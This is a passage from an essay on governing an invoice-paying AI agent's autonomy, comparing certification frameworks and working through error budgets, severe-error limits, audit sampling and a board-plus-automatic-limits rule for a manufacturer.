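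In their Knight Institute essay, Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate based on an outside body's assessment of an agent. If the certificate covered the invoice agent only while a person approved its payments, the manufacturer would need a new one before September.

| | CAGE-1 | CASE | Autonomy certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Tests of controls in 12 areas | Recent errors against a target | An outside body's assessment |
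| When autonomy can fall | After a review finds a weakness | As errors use up the budget | When a change invalidates the certificate |
| Main weakness | Good controls don't prove good judgement | Depends on finding and counting the errors | Needs a trusted outside body |
| Testing so far | Invented scenarios | Three studies, none of this rule | None; a proposal |

Testing is limited in every case. Sure presents before-and-after scores for the $75,000 payment under the heading "Observed difference", but the payment is an invented scenario and the scores don't come from observation. Sure suggests trying the framework on three to five agents before using it widely.

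Telukunta and colleagues classified 62 publicly documented agent failures, 22 software tools and 35 company deployments. In 82% of the failures, they found weaknesses at more than one level, such as a mistake by the agent combined with poor human supervision. They also rated all 35 deployments in the lowest band of their maturity scale, partly because they counted a control as absent if the company had not written about it publicly. These studies support their view that companies need several kinds of control, but the studies did not test whether companies that use error budgets have fewer incidents than companies that let a manager decide.

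### An error budget for 10,000 actions

In the CASE framework, the budget is the permitted error rate multiplied by the number of decisions. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a month and the company's target is 99.5% correct:

(1 − 0.995) × 10,000 = 50 errors a month

Suppose the company allows 50 errors and 20 have occurred. The team wants to remove another approval step and expects this to add 40 errors. The company refuses because the total would be 60. The team can then propose a smaller expansion or a better agent.

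The published rule makes autonomy depend only on how much of the error budget remains, and the forecast is an addition to it. Under the published rule alone, a company with 30 of its 50 errors left could call the budget healthy, approve the expansion and exceed the target within the month. Comparing the forecast with the remaining budget prevents this. The comparison also has to account for the date. If the 20 errors occurred in the first half of the month, the existing work will probably produce 20 more by the end, which leaves room for only ten from the expansion.

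A team can also enlarge the budget by adding actions. Suppose the expansion brings 4,000 new actions along with its 40 errors. The budget for 14,000 actions is 70 errors, so the total of 60 is within it. But the new work has an error rate of 1%, twice what the company allows, and the older work's lower error rate hides this. A separate budget for each type of action would expose the problem.

### Errors that a count misses

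A simple count treats every error alike. In this example, the agent has no limit on single payments.

| | Month A | Month B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 45 overpayments of $20 | One overpayment of $20 and one $400,000 payment to a fraudster |
| Loss | $900 | $400,020 |
| Budget left | 5 errors | 48 errors |
| Decision under a simple count | Stop expanding | Expand |

The company could also set the budget in dollars. If it tolerates 50 errors a month at the average invoice of $2,500, the budget is $125,000. The fraud would cost more than three times that, and autonomy would fall only after the money was lost.

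A clean record is also weak evidence about rare events. If an agent makes no severe errors in 10,000 actions, its true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At 10,000 actions a month, that would be up to three severe errors a month. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 actions without a severe error, which would take two and a half years. Severe errors therefore need hard limits from the beginning, such as a cap on each payment or a ban on changing bank details, however good the agent's record is.

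Removing the approval step creates another problem, because the clerk was the person finding the errors. With fewer errors found, less of the error budget appears to be used, and under the rule, that justifies still more autonomy. The company therefore needs another way to count errors. If someone carefully checks 200 payments and finds one error, the estimated error rate is 0.5%, which matches the target. But with so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 2.8%. Over 10,000 actions, that is between one error and about 280, against a budget of 50. Several months of samples would narrow the range.

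### A rule that combines a board with automatic limits

The manufacturer could divide the work so that a board decides how much authority an agent has and the platform enforces the decision. The rule might read as follows:

- **Trigger.** Nobody may remove an approval step, raise a limit or give an agent a new kind of action without a decision on its authority. A named manager decides low-risk cases, and the architecture board decides the rest, together with whoever owns the money or data at risk.
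- **Decision.** The board sets the permitted actions, the limits per action and per day, the actions that always need a person, the error budget, the person who can stop the agent, and a date on which the authority expires.
- **Enforcement.** Engineers turn the decision into policy as code, and someone outside the finance team tests it with payments that it should refuse. The finance team can't change these rules alone.
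- **Freedom within the limits.** The team can improve prompts, matching rules and reports with ordinary peer review and no board.
- **Automatic retreat.** If the agent uses up its error budget or makes one severe error, the platform restores the approval step. Only the person or board that granted the authority can remove it again.

The limits deal with severe errors and the budget with common ones. The expiry date catches gradual changes that nobody reported, such as a tenfold rise in the number of invoices. None of the research described here tests this combination. The case for it is that DORA's objections apply mainly to boards that approve a stream of releases, which this board would not do.

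Under this rule, requests will wait for a meeting, and teams may avoid asking if the wait is long. The company could promise an answer within ten working days and publish what a request must contain, since DORA found that a clear process is associated with better performance. The automatic limits will also stop some correct payments. If they hold 2% of the manufacturer's 4,000 monthly invoices, someone will have to review 80 a month.

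The board could also turn into a formality, like the ones at the UK firms that rejected nothing all year. The company should record how often the board changes requests and how often it refuses them. It could also have internal audit re-examine a few approvals each year. If the auditors keep finding weaknesses the board missed, the board needs different members or more time per case.

The change also takes staff time. Suppose the finance team spends two days preparing its request, five board members discuss it for half an hour, and an engineer takes two weeks to write and test the rules, about 100 hours in total. Checking 200 payments a month at three minutes each takes another 120 hours a year. The clerk's ten-second approvals take about 133 hours a year, so the manufacturer would lose time in the first year and save about 13 hours a year after that.

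Sampling saves more time as volume grows, because a sample's accuracy depends mostly on its size and hardly at all on the number of invoices it is drawn from. At 40,000 invoices a month, approving each one would take more than 1,300 hours a year, while checking the sample would still take 120. At 4,000 a month, the manufacturer might reasonably decide to have the clerk keep approving every invoice.
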